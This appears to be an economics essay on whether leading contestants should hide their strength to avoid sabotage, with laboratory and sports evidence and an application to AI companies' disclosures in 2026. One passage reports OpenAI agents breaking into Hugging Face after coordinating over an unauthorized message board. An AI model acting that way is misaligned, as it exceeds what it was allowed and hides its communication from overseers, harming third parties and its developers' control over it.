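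A display of strength deters others only if a weak contestant could not or would not imitate it. Reich (2022) argues in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps* that a state can prove its strength by deliberately making its own forces less effective. Strong states fight better with such a handicap than weak ones do, so accepting it is convincing evidence of strength. In Reich's model, this lets strong states reduce the risk of war without lowering their demands.

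But strength can also make threats less effective. *Goliath's Curse* (2010) considers states that are reluctant to give in to an aggressor because they worry about how it would affect their reputation. A challenger can overcome this reluctance by demanding less or offering something in return, but powerful challengers are more likely to underestimate how much is needed. The article's example is the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland.

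Strength may also attract people who want to back or join a likely winner. Ishida notes that strong workers with other job opportunities may prefer to show their ability early and then leave the firm, which would undermine late selection. These workers want to impress other employers, and a rival's sabotage no longer matters once they have left.

A contestant who stays has to weigh the support against the attacks. In the earlier example with a prize of 360, A's chance of winning is 33 percent if its rivals see its 2-unit lead. If they believe that nobody is ahead, they leave the lead intact, and A also gains by working and sabotaging slightly more, which raises its chance to about 47 percent. A therefore does better to hide the lead unless showing it brings in enough help to add another 3 units to A's output. It takes that much help because the rivals would respond to it with still more sabotage.

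Ideally, a contestant would show strength to supporters but not to rivals. Members of a secret alliance do this, as does an employee who tells only the boss about a new client. This approach works as long as the supporters can be trusted to keep the secret and can help without giving it away.

### What rivals infer from silence

Rivals may take a contestant's silence as a sign of weakness. Suppose contestants can prove their strength without effort or expense, and strength discourages rivals. The strongest contestant will then reveal their strength. Rivals will conclude that those who stay silent are weaker on average, which gives the strongest of the silent ones a reason to reveal their strength too. This continues until only the weakest are silent.

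If strength attracts attacks, weak contestants want to prove they are weak, and rivals will suspect that anyone who doesn't is strong. But weakness is much harder to prove than strength. In Ishida's model, producing 44 units proves that a worker is strong, because a weak one cannot do it, but producing 22 doesn't prove that a worker is weak, because a strong one can easily do that.

Strong workers therefore depend on weak workers to hide them. Suppose a test identified half of the weak workers in the example. The share of strong workers among those still unidentified would rise from 10 to 18 percent. Weak workers would then sabotage any unidentified rival, even though the test had identified no strong workers.

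In Slantchev's model, silence is evidence of weakness but not proof. In the numerical example, a low demand reduces the opponent's estimate of the probability that the state is strong from one half to one third. In 1950, American officials drew a much stronger inference from the lack of obvious Chinese preparations, which was a crucial factor in their conclusion that the risk of intervention was negligible.

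Serena (2021), in *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, finds that an organizer who wants to maximize effort should commit to revealing two contestants' abilities only if both are strong. A strong contestant who hears nothing can then infer that the other is weak.

Silence reveals nothing if someone chose it before they had anything to hide. *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024) models an organizer who decides in advance whether to announce the number of contestants. In theory, keeping the number secret doesn't change average effort or sabotage, but it raises total output, mainly because someone who is unknowingly the only contestant still works hard. Similarly, a contestant who has never published results gives little away by staying quiet, but one who suddenly stops publishing may arouse suspicion.

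### When hiding pays and when display pays

The conditions below can conflict. For example, a contestant may face one rival who would give up after seeing its strength and two others who would join forces against it.

| | Favors hiding | Favors display |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' strength | Close enough that they would fight harder | So far behind that they would give up |
| Number of rivals who can do damage | Several | One or none |
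| Size of the lead | Rivals can still cancel it | Beyond reach |
| Rivals' best response to strength | To prepare or attack | To concede |
| Supporters and whoever awards the prize | Can learn of the strength privately | See only what is public |
| Others who stay silent | Many, most of them weak | Few, and silence would cost the contestant support or invite a challenge |

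## Evidence from experiments and sport

People who sabotage a colleague usually hide it, so employers have few records of who harmed whom. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where experimenters see every choice, and from sport, where referees record fouls. One exception is a survey by the economists Drago and Garvey of Australian employees, who, as Chowdhury and Gürtler report, tended to help one another less when their pay depended on relative performance. But refusing to help is a mild form of sabotage at most, and the finding doesn't show whether the strongest employees got the least help.

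### Whom people attack in the laboratory

Harbring and colleagues had 180 students in Bonn play three-person contests, with each group staying together for 30 rounds. In each round, players first decided separately for each rival whether to raise that rival's cost of effort. They then chose their own effort, and each player's chance of winning was their share of the group's total effort. Effort cost underdogs 40 percent more than favorites. One attack raised the victim's costs by 20 percent and two raised them by 40 percent, so a favorite attacked by both rivals had the same costs as an underdog attacked by neither. In half of the groups, players learned who had sabotaged them.

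The table shows how often players used their opportunities for sabotage:

| | Saboteurs unknown | Saboteurs known |
|---|---|---|
| **One favorite, two underdogs** | | |
| Underdogs against the favorite | 74% | 56% |
| Underdogs against each other | 67% | 42% |
| Favorite against the underdogs | 50% | 61% |
| **Two favorites, one underdog** | | |
| Favorites against each other | 61% | 42% |
| Favorites against the underdog | 55% | 36% |
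| Underdog against the favorites | 50% | 43% |
| **Three equal players** | 48% | 54% |

Sabotage cost so little that, in theory, everyone should have attacked both rivals every time. Any preference for attacking the favorite therefore comes from how people departed from the theory.

When the saboteurs were unknown, a lone favorite suffered 74 percent of the possible attacks on it, and each underdog suffered 58 percent. The underdogs attacked the favorite only slightly more often than they attacked each other, and that difference could be due to chance, so the gap is weaker evidence of targeting than it seems. More than half of the gap arose because the favorite, who could attack only underdogs, committed less sabotage than they did.

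When players knew who had attacked them, the underdogs clearly preferred to attack the favorite, by 56 to 42 percent. Yet the favorite suffered barely more sabotage than each underdog, because it now attacked them more often. The amount of sabotage a contestant receives therefore doesn't reliably show whom rivals prefer to attack. Players in these groups were also more likely to attack someone who had attacked them in the previous round. Perhaps the underdogs held back from attacking each other to avoid retaliation.

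Two favorites attacked each other somewhat more than they attacked the underdog, as in Münster's model, but the evidence is weak. Each version of the contest had only ten groups, so small differences are hard to tell from chance.

How much sabotage a contestant suffers can depend as much on the rivals as on the contestant. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Dato and Nieken in which men sabotaged their opponents more than women did. In contests between a man and a woman, the woman therefore suffered more sabotage than the man, even if he would have sabotaged another man just as much.

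In the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, groups of eight students spent half an hour printing letters, putting them into envelopes and hand-addressing the envelopes. They then counted one another's envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. In some sessions these reports affected everyone's pay and helped decide who won a $25 bonus. A postal worker later counted and rated the same envelopes, so the experimenters could compare the students' reports with an impartial assessment.

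When the reports affected who won the bonus, students undercounted the output of people who had produced more than they had, reporting a lead of four envelopes as about three. They did not systematically undercount those who had produced less. Undercounting carried no penalty, so anyone who cared only about the bonus would have reported zero for all seven rivals, but this happened in only nine individual reports. Most students who cheated seem to have wanted to shrink a rival's lead without telling an outrageous lie.

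Some of this hostility had no strategic purpose, which makes it closer to spite than to sabotage as defined here. In contests where only the experimenters' assessment counted, students still marked one another down by almost half as much as when their reports affected pay.

Contestants who take the lead during a contest also attract sabotage. In an experiment by Gürtler and colleagues, which Chowdhury and Gürtler summarize, players competed in three-person contests over several rounds. Those who entered the final round with a lead suffered more sabotage than the others. Of the experiments described here, this one most closely matches the situation in Gürtler and Münster's model.

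### Contests between two sides

In contests between two sides, heavier sabotage of the stronger side is not evidence of targeting, but it does show which side sabotages more.

In *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) had pairs of people compete at a real task. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the better players in this experiment suffered more sabotage. Vandegrift and Yavas also compared pairs that stayed together with pairs that changed between contests. People in fixed pairs sabotaged less often but did more damage when they did. Less able participants also performed worse in fixed pairs, perhaps because they got discouraged and gave up after learning that they faced a stronger opponent every time.

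Judo provides evidence from contests with much more at stake. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) analyzed 1,422 fights at the 2007 and 2009 world championships. They measured sabotage by the penalties that referees give for minor offenses, such as bending back an opponent's finger to break a grip, and ability by each fighter's world ranking relative to the others in the same weight class.

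Fighters collected more penalties against higher-ranked opponents, and slightly fewer if they ranked highly themselves. The correlation between a fighter's penalties and the opponent's ranking was only 0.15, so that ranking alone explains about 2 percent of the variation in penalties. Still, under the 2007 rules, the estimated chance of at least one penalty rose from roughly 25 percent against the lowest-ranked opponent to a little over 40 percent against the highest-ranked.

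A change in the rules suggests that fighters incur many of these penalties on purpose. In 2007, a first penalty gave the opponent a small score, but by 2009 it was only a warning. The share of fighters with at least one penalty rose from 34 to 58 percent, and the average number per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. If the penalties were all accidental, the rule change would not have led fighters to commit more offenses. However, referees may have been readier to penalize a fighter when a first penalty no longer affected the score.

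But a penalty doesn't always mean that a fighter tried to sabotage the opponent. Fighters are also penalized for fighting too defensively, avoiding combat and stepping outside the contest area, and a strong opponent who attacks constantly may force a weaker fighter into all three. The opponent's ranking affected a fighter's penalties more than two and a half times as strongly as the fighter's own ranking did. This could be because strong fighters draw penalties by the way they fight, or because opponents deliberately obstruct them. The data may also understate sabotage of the strongest fighters, because about 60 percent of fights ended early with a decisive move, and an opponent who loses quickly has little time to collect penalties.

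*Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants* (Deutscher, Frick and colleagues, 2013) develops the model mentioned earlier, in which the weaker side gains less from productive effort and so sabotages more. An earlier summary of the study, *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants* (Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues), covers 765 matches over three seasons in Germany's top soccer league. It uses betting odds to identify the stronger team, successful tackles to measure productive effort and fouls to measure sabotage. Favorites made a larger share of the successful tackles, and underdogs committed a larger share of the fouls. Matches between unequal teams were also less intense, which is consistent with the ordinary discouragement effect.

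This pattern could appear even if nobody fouled on purpose. A slower player who arrives late may miss the ball and hit the opponent instead, which counts as both a failed tackle and a foul. A skillful dribbler also draws more fouls than a teammate who passes immediately.

Still, fouls respond to incentives. When Spain's top league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams committed more fouls, according to a study by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe. Teams also fielded more attackers and more defenders, so they seem to have increased both productive effort and sabotage. Carpenter and colleagues note that the two canceled out, leaving the number of goals unchanged. Another study of the same change found that teams that were already winning became more likely to have a player sent off. Leaders may therefore commit sabotage to protect a lead,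 as well as being targets of it.

The score can affect sabotage as much as the teams' underlying strength. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, a study of European soccer, finds that fouls and cards increase more among favorites who are losing badly than among losing underdogs. Frustration may explain this better than calculation, since a foul can do little for a team that is several goals behind. The study also finds that yellow cards are most common when one goal separates the teams, which fits the prediction that sabotage is most useful in a close contest.

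Horse racing has many competitors, so jockeys can choose whom to obstruct. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a study by Brown and Chowdhury that compared ordinary British races with handicap races, in which better horses carry more weight. The handicap made the highest-ranked horse less likely to win, as intended, but it also made sabotage (bumping another horse, blocking its path or riding dangerously) more likely.

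Again, the most likely explanation is that sabotage is more useful in a close race. But evenly matched horses also run closer together, so jockeys in handicap races may collide more often by accident. The result doesn't show whether the best horse suffers most of the sabotage, but it suggests that organizers who even out contestants' chances may provoke more of it.

### Whether people work less when they expect sabotage

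The envelope experiment gives the clearest measure of how much the prospect of sabotage can reduce effort. The table shows average output per student in half an hour. "Adjusted for quality" means the number of envelopes multiplied by their quality rating.

| | Pay per envelope | Contest without sabotage | Contest with sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
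| Adjusted for quality by the other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The postal worker's figures leave out the effect of false reports, so they measure the students' actual work. Output was 22 percent lower in the contest with sabotage than in the one without, and it was also lower than when there was no contest.

Carpenter and colleagues attribute the fall to the students' expectations. In the contest with sabotage, only 60 percent of students said they had expected others to report their output correctly, compared with 88 percent of all participants. Students who expected honest reports produced almost five more quality-adjusted envelopes than those who did not. Once the analysis takes these expectations into account, allowing sabotage has no further effect on output.

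This explanation is plausible, but the experimenters asked about expectations only at the end of the session, when students who had done poor work may have been more willing to say they had expected unfair treatment. Students who expected correct reports were also less inclined to undercount others. *Gender Differences in Sabotage* similarly traces the gap between men's and women's sabotage to uncertainty about what the opponent will do. People who expect sabotage may therefore commit it themselves, as well as work less.

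The fall in output doesn't show that students held back in the strict sense. Their pay depended on the number of envelopes multiplied by the quality rating, so a low rating reduced the value of every envelope a student had produced. In theory, such multiplicative damage can reduce effort even if nobody singles out the strongest. Students may have had a motive to hold back, because rivals saw their output before deciding how to report it. But rivals concealed only about a quarter of a typical lead, so students still gained by producing more.

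Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) found a similar effect in an experiment without any prize. As Chowdhury and Gürtler describe it, participants received a fixed wage for a real task, so they had no financial reason to work hard or to outdo anyone. Some participants learned their rank, and they performed significantly better than those who did not. Another group learned their ranks and could also pay to damage other people's performance. Output in that group was significantly lower than in the group that only learned their ranks, partly because of the damage and partly because people who expected sabotage worked less. Balafoutas and colleagues add that the less competent participants committed more of the sabotage.

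Rank evidently matters to people even when it brings no money, so a reputation as the best could be enough to attract attacks. But as in the envelope experiment, the finding concerns participants in general and doesn't show that those at the top reduced their effort more than the rest.

In Harbring and colleagues' experiment, favorites showed no sign of reducing their effort. Lone favorites suffered the most sabotage when saboteurs were unknown, yet they chose an average effort of 127, compared with 123 among three equal players. Holding back could not prevent sabotage in the same round, because players committed sabotage before anyone chose an effort level. However, sabotage seemed to discourage its victims in some rounds. When two favorites had each been attacked once and the underdog had not, the favorites made less effort than the underdog, even though their costs were still lower. Being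 attacked may hurt morale more than starting at a disadvantage does, although the evidence for this is weak.

### Hiding the standings

Gürtler and colleagues tested more directly whether contestants hold back to avoid sabotage, along with their proposal that employers hide interim standings. In their experiment, the prospect of later sabotage reduced early effort, and participants worked harder when they could not see the standings. When standings are hidden, sabotage is still possible but taking the lead no longer makes someone a target, so hiding them isolates holding back much better than banning sabotage would.

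Hiding standings can also raise effort by preventing ordinary discouragement, because nobody knows who is far behind or far ahead. Ruling out this explanation would require comparing visible and hidden standings in a contest where sabotage is impossible. Charness and colleagues' experiment partly does this. When participants could not sabotage each other, telling them their ranks made them work harder, so hiding the standings should have reduced effort if sabotage played no role. But those participants earned a fixed wage, and people competing for a prize may react differently to learning that they are behind.

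An employer may also find it hard to keep the standings secret. Gürtler and Harbring studied employers who cannot commit in advance to a feedback policy. In their model, the employer reveals the standings when the contestants are close, and their laboratory results provide some support for this. Contestants can then infer from silence that somebody is well ahead, which the employer would want to hide if leaders attract sabotage.

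These studies support the idea that leaders benefit from secrecy. But because the organizer controls what the contestants know about one another, the studies don't show whether strong contestants would choose to conceal their results, or pay to do so.

### Small stakes and a null result

The stakes in Harbring and colleagues' experiment were small, with winning a round worth about 83 euro cents more than losing it and each act of sabotage costing less than half a cent. The instructions avoided the word "sabotage" and asked players to choose a "cost level" for each rival. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that a larger gap between the winner's and the loser's pay led to more effort and more sabotage, and that people committed less sabotage when it was called by that name. Real contests usually have larger prizes, but participants know they are doing harm and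 may face punishment. The experimental results therefore do not establish how common sabotage is outside the laboratory or how much effort it discourages.

Professional sport has high stakes but offers little evidence about holding back. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, looked for effects of an early lead in 573 European soccer pairings, each decided over two games. A random draw determined which team hosted the first game. The home team won 53 percent of the first games and lost only 21 percent, so the draw gave one team a much better chance of an early lead, regardless of ability.

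The random draw matters because better teams often play the second game at home when the order isn't random. An earlier study that included such pairings found that the team at home in the second game won 55 percent of the time, but part of that advantage may have come from those teams' greater ability.

With a random draw, Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach found no evidence that an early lead encouraged the leaders or discouraged their opponents, and little evidence that trailing teams took more risks. In a later version of the study, they also tested whether leaders use sabotage to protect their lead and found no support for it. The team at home in the second game won 52.2 percent of the pairings, which is not significantly different from half. Chance alone would typically move that figure by about 2 percentage points in a sample of this size, so the study rules out a large effect but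 not a small one.

The final result of a pairing can also hide effects that cancel each other, for instance if leaders play with more confidence but suffer more fouls. Because each pairing has only two teams, the null result is also compatible with Gürtler and Münster's model, in which taking the lead is dangerous only when at least two rivals can attack the leader.

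## Whether leading AI companies have reason to play down their progress

A contestant has reason to avoid the lead if there is a single prize, at least two rivals can see who is ahead and attack them, and the contestant cannot build a lead large enough to survive the attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respectively, compete to build the most capable AI models. How well the theory fits them depends partly on what they could do to sabotage one another.

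### What would count as sabotage

The clearest case of sabotage would be breaking into a rival's computers and destroying its work. AI systems can already break into other companies' computers. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of an attack by several of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own). Over several days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This wasn't sabotage as defined here, because the agents coordinated over a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorized, and Hugging Face isn't competing for the lead.

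A lawsuit is sabotage if a company brings it mainly to occupy a rival's staff and delay its products, rather than to get compensation for a real injury. The motive for lobbying can be just as ambiguous. A company might campaign for a rule that applies only to models above a certain size, knowing that only the leader has a model that large. This isn't sabotage if the company would want the same rule when it was ahead. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it would, since few companies would admit to wanting a law in order to slow a competitor.

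Copying a leader's model only partly fits the definition of sabotage. The copy may take some of the leader's customers, but the copier would want it even if the leader lost nothing. Challengers are also less tempted to wait for someone else to do the copying than to wait for someone else to commit sabotage, because a copied method mainly benefits whoever copied it. A leader therefore has more reason to expect copying than sabotage.

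When a company hires away a rival's researchers, it gains the work that the rival loses. Such hiring is sabotage only to the extent that the company pays more than the researchers' work is worth to it because it also values the rival's loss.

### One prize or a shared market

So far, the AI market has been growing fast enough for several companies to prosper. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

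When companies share a market, rivals have less reason to single out the leader. Suppose companies A, B and C produce 50, 30 and 20 units and divide the market in proportion to their output. If C destroys 5 units of either rival's output, C's share rises from 20 to about 21 percent. C prefers to attack A only if the damage is proportional to the target's output. Destroying a tenth of A's output would give C 21.1 percent of the market, while destroying a tenth of B's would give it 20.6 percent.

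Holding back is also less attractive. If B and C together destroyed a fifth of A's output, A would still have 44 percent of the market. If A instead cut its output to 30 units and escaped sabotage entirely, it would have 37.5 percent. A does better to lead and accept the sabotage, unless the extra work costs more than the additional market share is worth.

This could change if AI takes over most AI research. The first company to reach that point might improve its models too quickly for anyone to catch up, which would make the contest much more like one with a single prize. Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for the company's share sale as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build its own successors, and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Companies that believe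 in such a prize have more reason to sabotage a leader, and to fear sabotage, than they would if only today's revenues were at stake.

### How many rivals, and how large a lead

The AI industry clearly has enough rivals for them to target the strongest. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, but said the lead might not last because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI work. By the third quarter, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI and others.

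When the lead changes hands within months, slow forms of sabotage are of little use against the leader. A lawsuit can take years, and by the time it hurts the defendant, another company may be in front. Breaking into a rival's systems works faster, but it is a crime, and a company caught doing it could lose its customers as well as the contest.

Some rivals also profit from one another's success, whereas in the contest models a rival gains nothing from the leader's work. Rijo puts Anthropic's spending commitments to Google's cloud business at about $121 billion. Google could do Anthropic great harm by cutting off its rented computers, but Google would lose one of its own largest sources of future revenue.

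Whether a leader can get beyond reach depends largely on how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

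Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in research work. Progress comes from both more computing power for training and better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. On that assumption, with the same computing power, finding them twice as fast takes four times as much labor, and three times as fast takes nine times as much.

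Cotra also accounts for methods becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easier ideas, and roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. No company could match that gain by hiring more people. Cotra writes that if better AI keeps raising researchers' productivity, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

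But a large lead requires rivals to be slower. Suppose one company is three months ahead and its pace doubles while its rivals' doesn't. After a year, it is ahead by fifteen months of progress at the old pace. If the rivals' pace doubles too, the lead shrinks from three months to six weeks.

A company that is hard to catch can still be vulnerable to sabotage. If its research runs at double speed, an attack that stops work for a month loses it two months of progress at the old pace. Faster research therefore helps a company build a lead but makes each interruption more damaging.

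A leading company that expects to get too far ahead for rivals to stop it has little reason to slow down before then. It has more reason to hide its progress, because attacks would do the most harm while it was ahead but still vulnerable.

### What rivals can see

Rivals can test one another's released models, but companies also use stronger models that they haven't released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see one sudden jump in ability and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

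Even with full access, progress is hard to measure. METR's main public evidence is an index of test scores, and Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the tests. METR estimated from this index that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic itself doesn't always know how fast it is progressing. In the November 2 version of its prospectus, the company admitted that it had recognized a significant acceleration only afterward (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Test results come only after the research that produced them.

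AI companies' standings are only partly visible, so a leading company has less reason to hold back. It can do the research and keep the resulting model to itself for a while. But it can't sell a model nobody knows about, so it loses more revenue the longer it hides one. An unreleased model is also weak evidence of deliberate concealment, because the company may still be testing it.

### Reasons to display and reasons to hide

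AI companies have strong commercial reasons to show their strength. They need investors' money to pay for computers, and Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, the November 17 version of its prospectus, describes a public offering of 825 million shares. Customers want capable models, and their payments fund computing power for the next ones. A company that hid its strength would therefore risk losing the money it needs to stay competitive.

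Recruits may want to work on the best models, but some have other priorities. The researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to the news site The State of AI. The site argues that the company's warnings about catastrophe have long helped it stand out commercially. Such warnings may also advertise strength, because only a powerful technology could be so dangerous.

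The reasons to hide are fear of imitation, regulation and sabotage. Each calls for hiding something different:

| Motive | What the company would be expected to do |
|---|---|
| Attracting investors, customers or recruits | Publicize results, perhaps even from unreleased models |
| Fear of imitation | Hide methods, but not necessarily results |
| Fear of regulation | Play down abilities that could bring new rules or duties |
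| Fear of sabotage | Hide from rivals how far ahead it is, even if they could not copy its methods |

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's assessment

In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on the dangers of its models, in which it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a twofold speedup, and the company added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

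METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Of the 2026 cases, this is the closest to a leading company playing down its progress.

Fear of sabotage does not explain well why Anthropic might prefer "less than twice as fast" to "about twice as fast", since a rival would learn almost as much about its position from either phrase. The difference matters much more under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. Past that threshold, the company plans to record all critical AI development, look for threats from insiders (including its AI systems) and do more ambitious security research. Anthropic therefore had a reason to prefer a figure below two even if it had no rivals.

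The report may also have been an honest judgment about uncertain evidence. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models hadn't.

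Anthropic's earlier measurements were weak as well. METR's (2026) review of the company's February report criticized a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. That mistake made AI look less capable, but it seems more like carelessness than a plan to mislead competitors.

The November assessment involved more secrecy. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it "could accelerate other AI developers". What Anthropic withheld fits this fear of imitation. It let METR announce that progress had roughly doubled, but not publish estimates of how much Anthropic's methods had improved. If Anthropic had feared attack as the front-runner, it would have had more reason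 to withhold the announcement than the estimates.

Some of the redactions could serve both purposes. Anthropic also withheld forecasts for future models and details of what might hold its research back. The forecasts would help rivals judge how far ahead the company expects to get, and the bottlenecks would show a saboteur what to target. But the same information would also help a competitor plan its own research, which is the only danger Anthropic mentioned.

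### The securities filing

Anthropic was more open about its progress in each version of its prospectus. On November 2, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy. On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that this doesn't contradict a document from the day before, in which Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The earlier document was about that model alone, while the prospectus was about the direction of the company's research.

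A company trying to look weaker would be unlikely to announce this to investors, but Anthropic may have had to disclose it. The State of AI notes that a prospectus carries legal liability, so managers must take warnings in it more seriously than those in an essay or interview. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, which suggests that the company included the warnings more out of legal caution than as advertising. US securities law also restricts what a company may say outside its prospectus when it is about to sell shares to the public.

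Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of playing down the danger of its technology, rather than its progress, in the October version. He says the company mentions the danger only briefly in order to sound like a normal business, presumably to investors. Others suspected Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results because the October version left them out. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too little time to prepare them properly, and the company added them a week later.

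### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind at first described its progress much more modestly. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

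The two statements can both be true, so they don't show that the company first hid the speed-up and then admitted it. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, as Cotra argues, a company needs more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. AI could then be a major factor in progress that isn't getting faster. The statements also came several weeks apart, and the models and the way people used them may have changed in that time.

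If Google DeepMind did play down the speed-up in October, it might have wanted to avoid alarming regulators or the public. Fear of sabotage would fit less well with Kavukcuoglu's later remarks, because the company still had strong rivals when the interview appeared.

OpenAI publicized the strength of a model that rivals couldn't examine. On October 6, it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by the unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

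The manuscripts let mathematicians, customers and possible recruits judge the results without giving competitors the model. OpenAI may also have wanted to be useful to mathematics. Either way, it showed rivals that it had something stronger than its public products, which a company afraid of becoming a target would try to hide. It was not the only company to reveal its progress. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) describes how two leading AI companies disclosed in a single week of September that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself.

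### Whether anyone is slowing down

A company can hide its results without doing less research, and Anthropic has not tried to avoid the lead by working less. Rijo reports that Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computers and infrastructure, have reached about $895 billion. In the third quarter it also spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power reserved years ahead. That spending helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter into a loss of $567 million.

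Spending on computers doesn't show how much computing time goes to research, since customers use the computers too. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment. The doubling of Anthropic's pace is better evidence that it hasn't held back.

In an essay of September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. But a company that feared becoming a target would want to slow down relative to its rivals, and Amodei wanted everyone to slow down. Anthropic has also said that it can't commit to following on its own the recommendations it makes for the industry. The more obvious explanation for the proposal is the one Amodei gave, that AI could outrun people's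 ability to understand and control it. A skeptic might suspect a leading company of wanting to preserve its lead by slowing everyone else, which would make the proposal closer to sabotage than to a defense against it.

None of these cases shows a company hiding results or slowing its work because it feared sabotage. Such a fear could still influence decisions that companies explain in other ways, since they have little reason to announce it. But Anthropic and OpenAI revealed how strong they were and withheld mainly what would help others match them, which isn't the pattern that fear of sabotage would produce.

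### The June order

The clearest case of strength bringing a penalty in 2026 involved the US government. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had called only for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

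The Commerce Department doesn't compete with Anthropic for customers, so its order was not sabotage by a rival. If a competitor had lobbied for the order to gain ground, that would be sabotage, but the withdrawal alone is not evidence that one did. Government restraint also differs from sabotage because a rule about dangerous abilities applies to every company whose models have them, including those in second or third place, while rivals stop attacking a leader once it is no longer the most likely winner.

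Still, restraint of this kind can affect the strongest companies first, and give them a similar reason to play down what their models can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic lists its dispute with the Pentagon among the risks for investors. But the company announced in November that it had crossed its own safety threshold, which would be hard to explain if it had learned from the June order to look weaker.

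A company could also hide its progress from rivals without hiding it from the government, because the voluntary framework would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic warns investors that it could fall behind if tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries let competitors in less regulated places develop AI faster.

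## Whether leading states have reason to play down their AI progress

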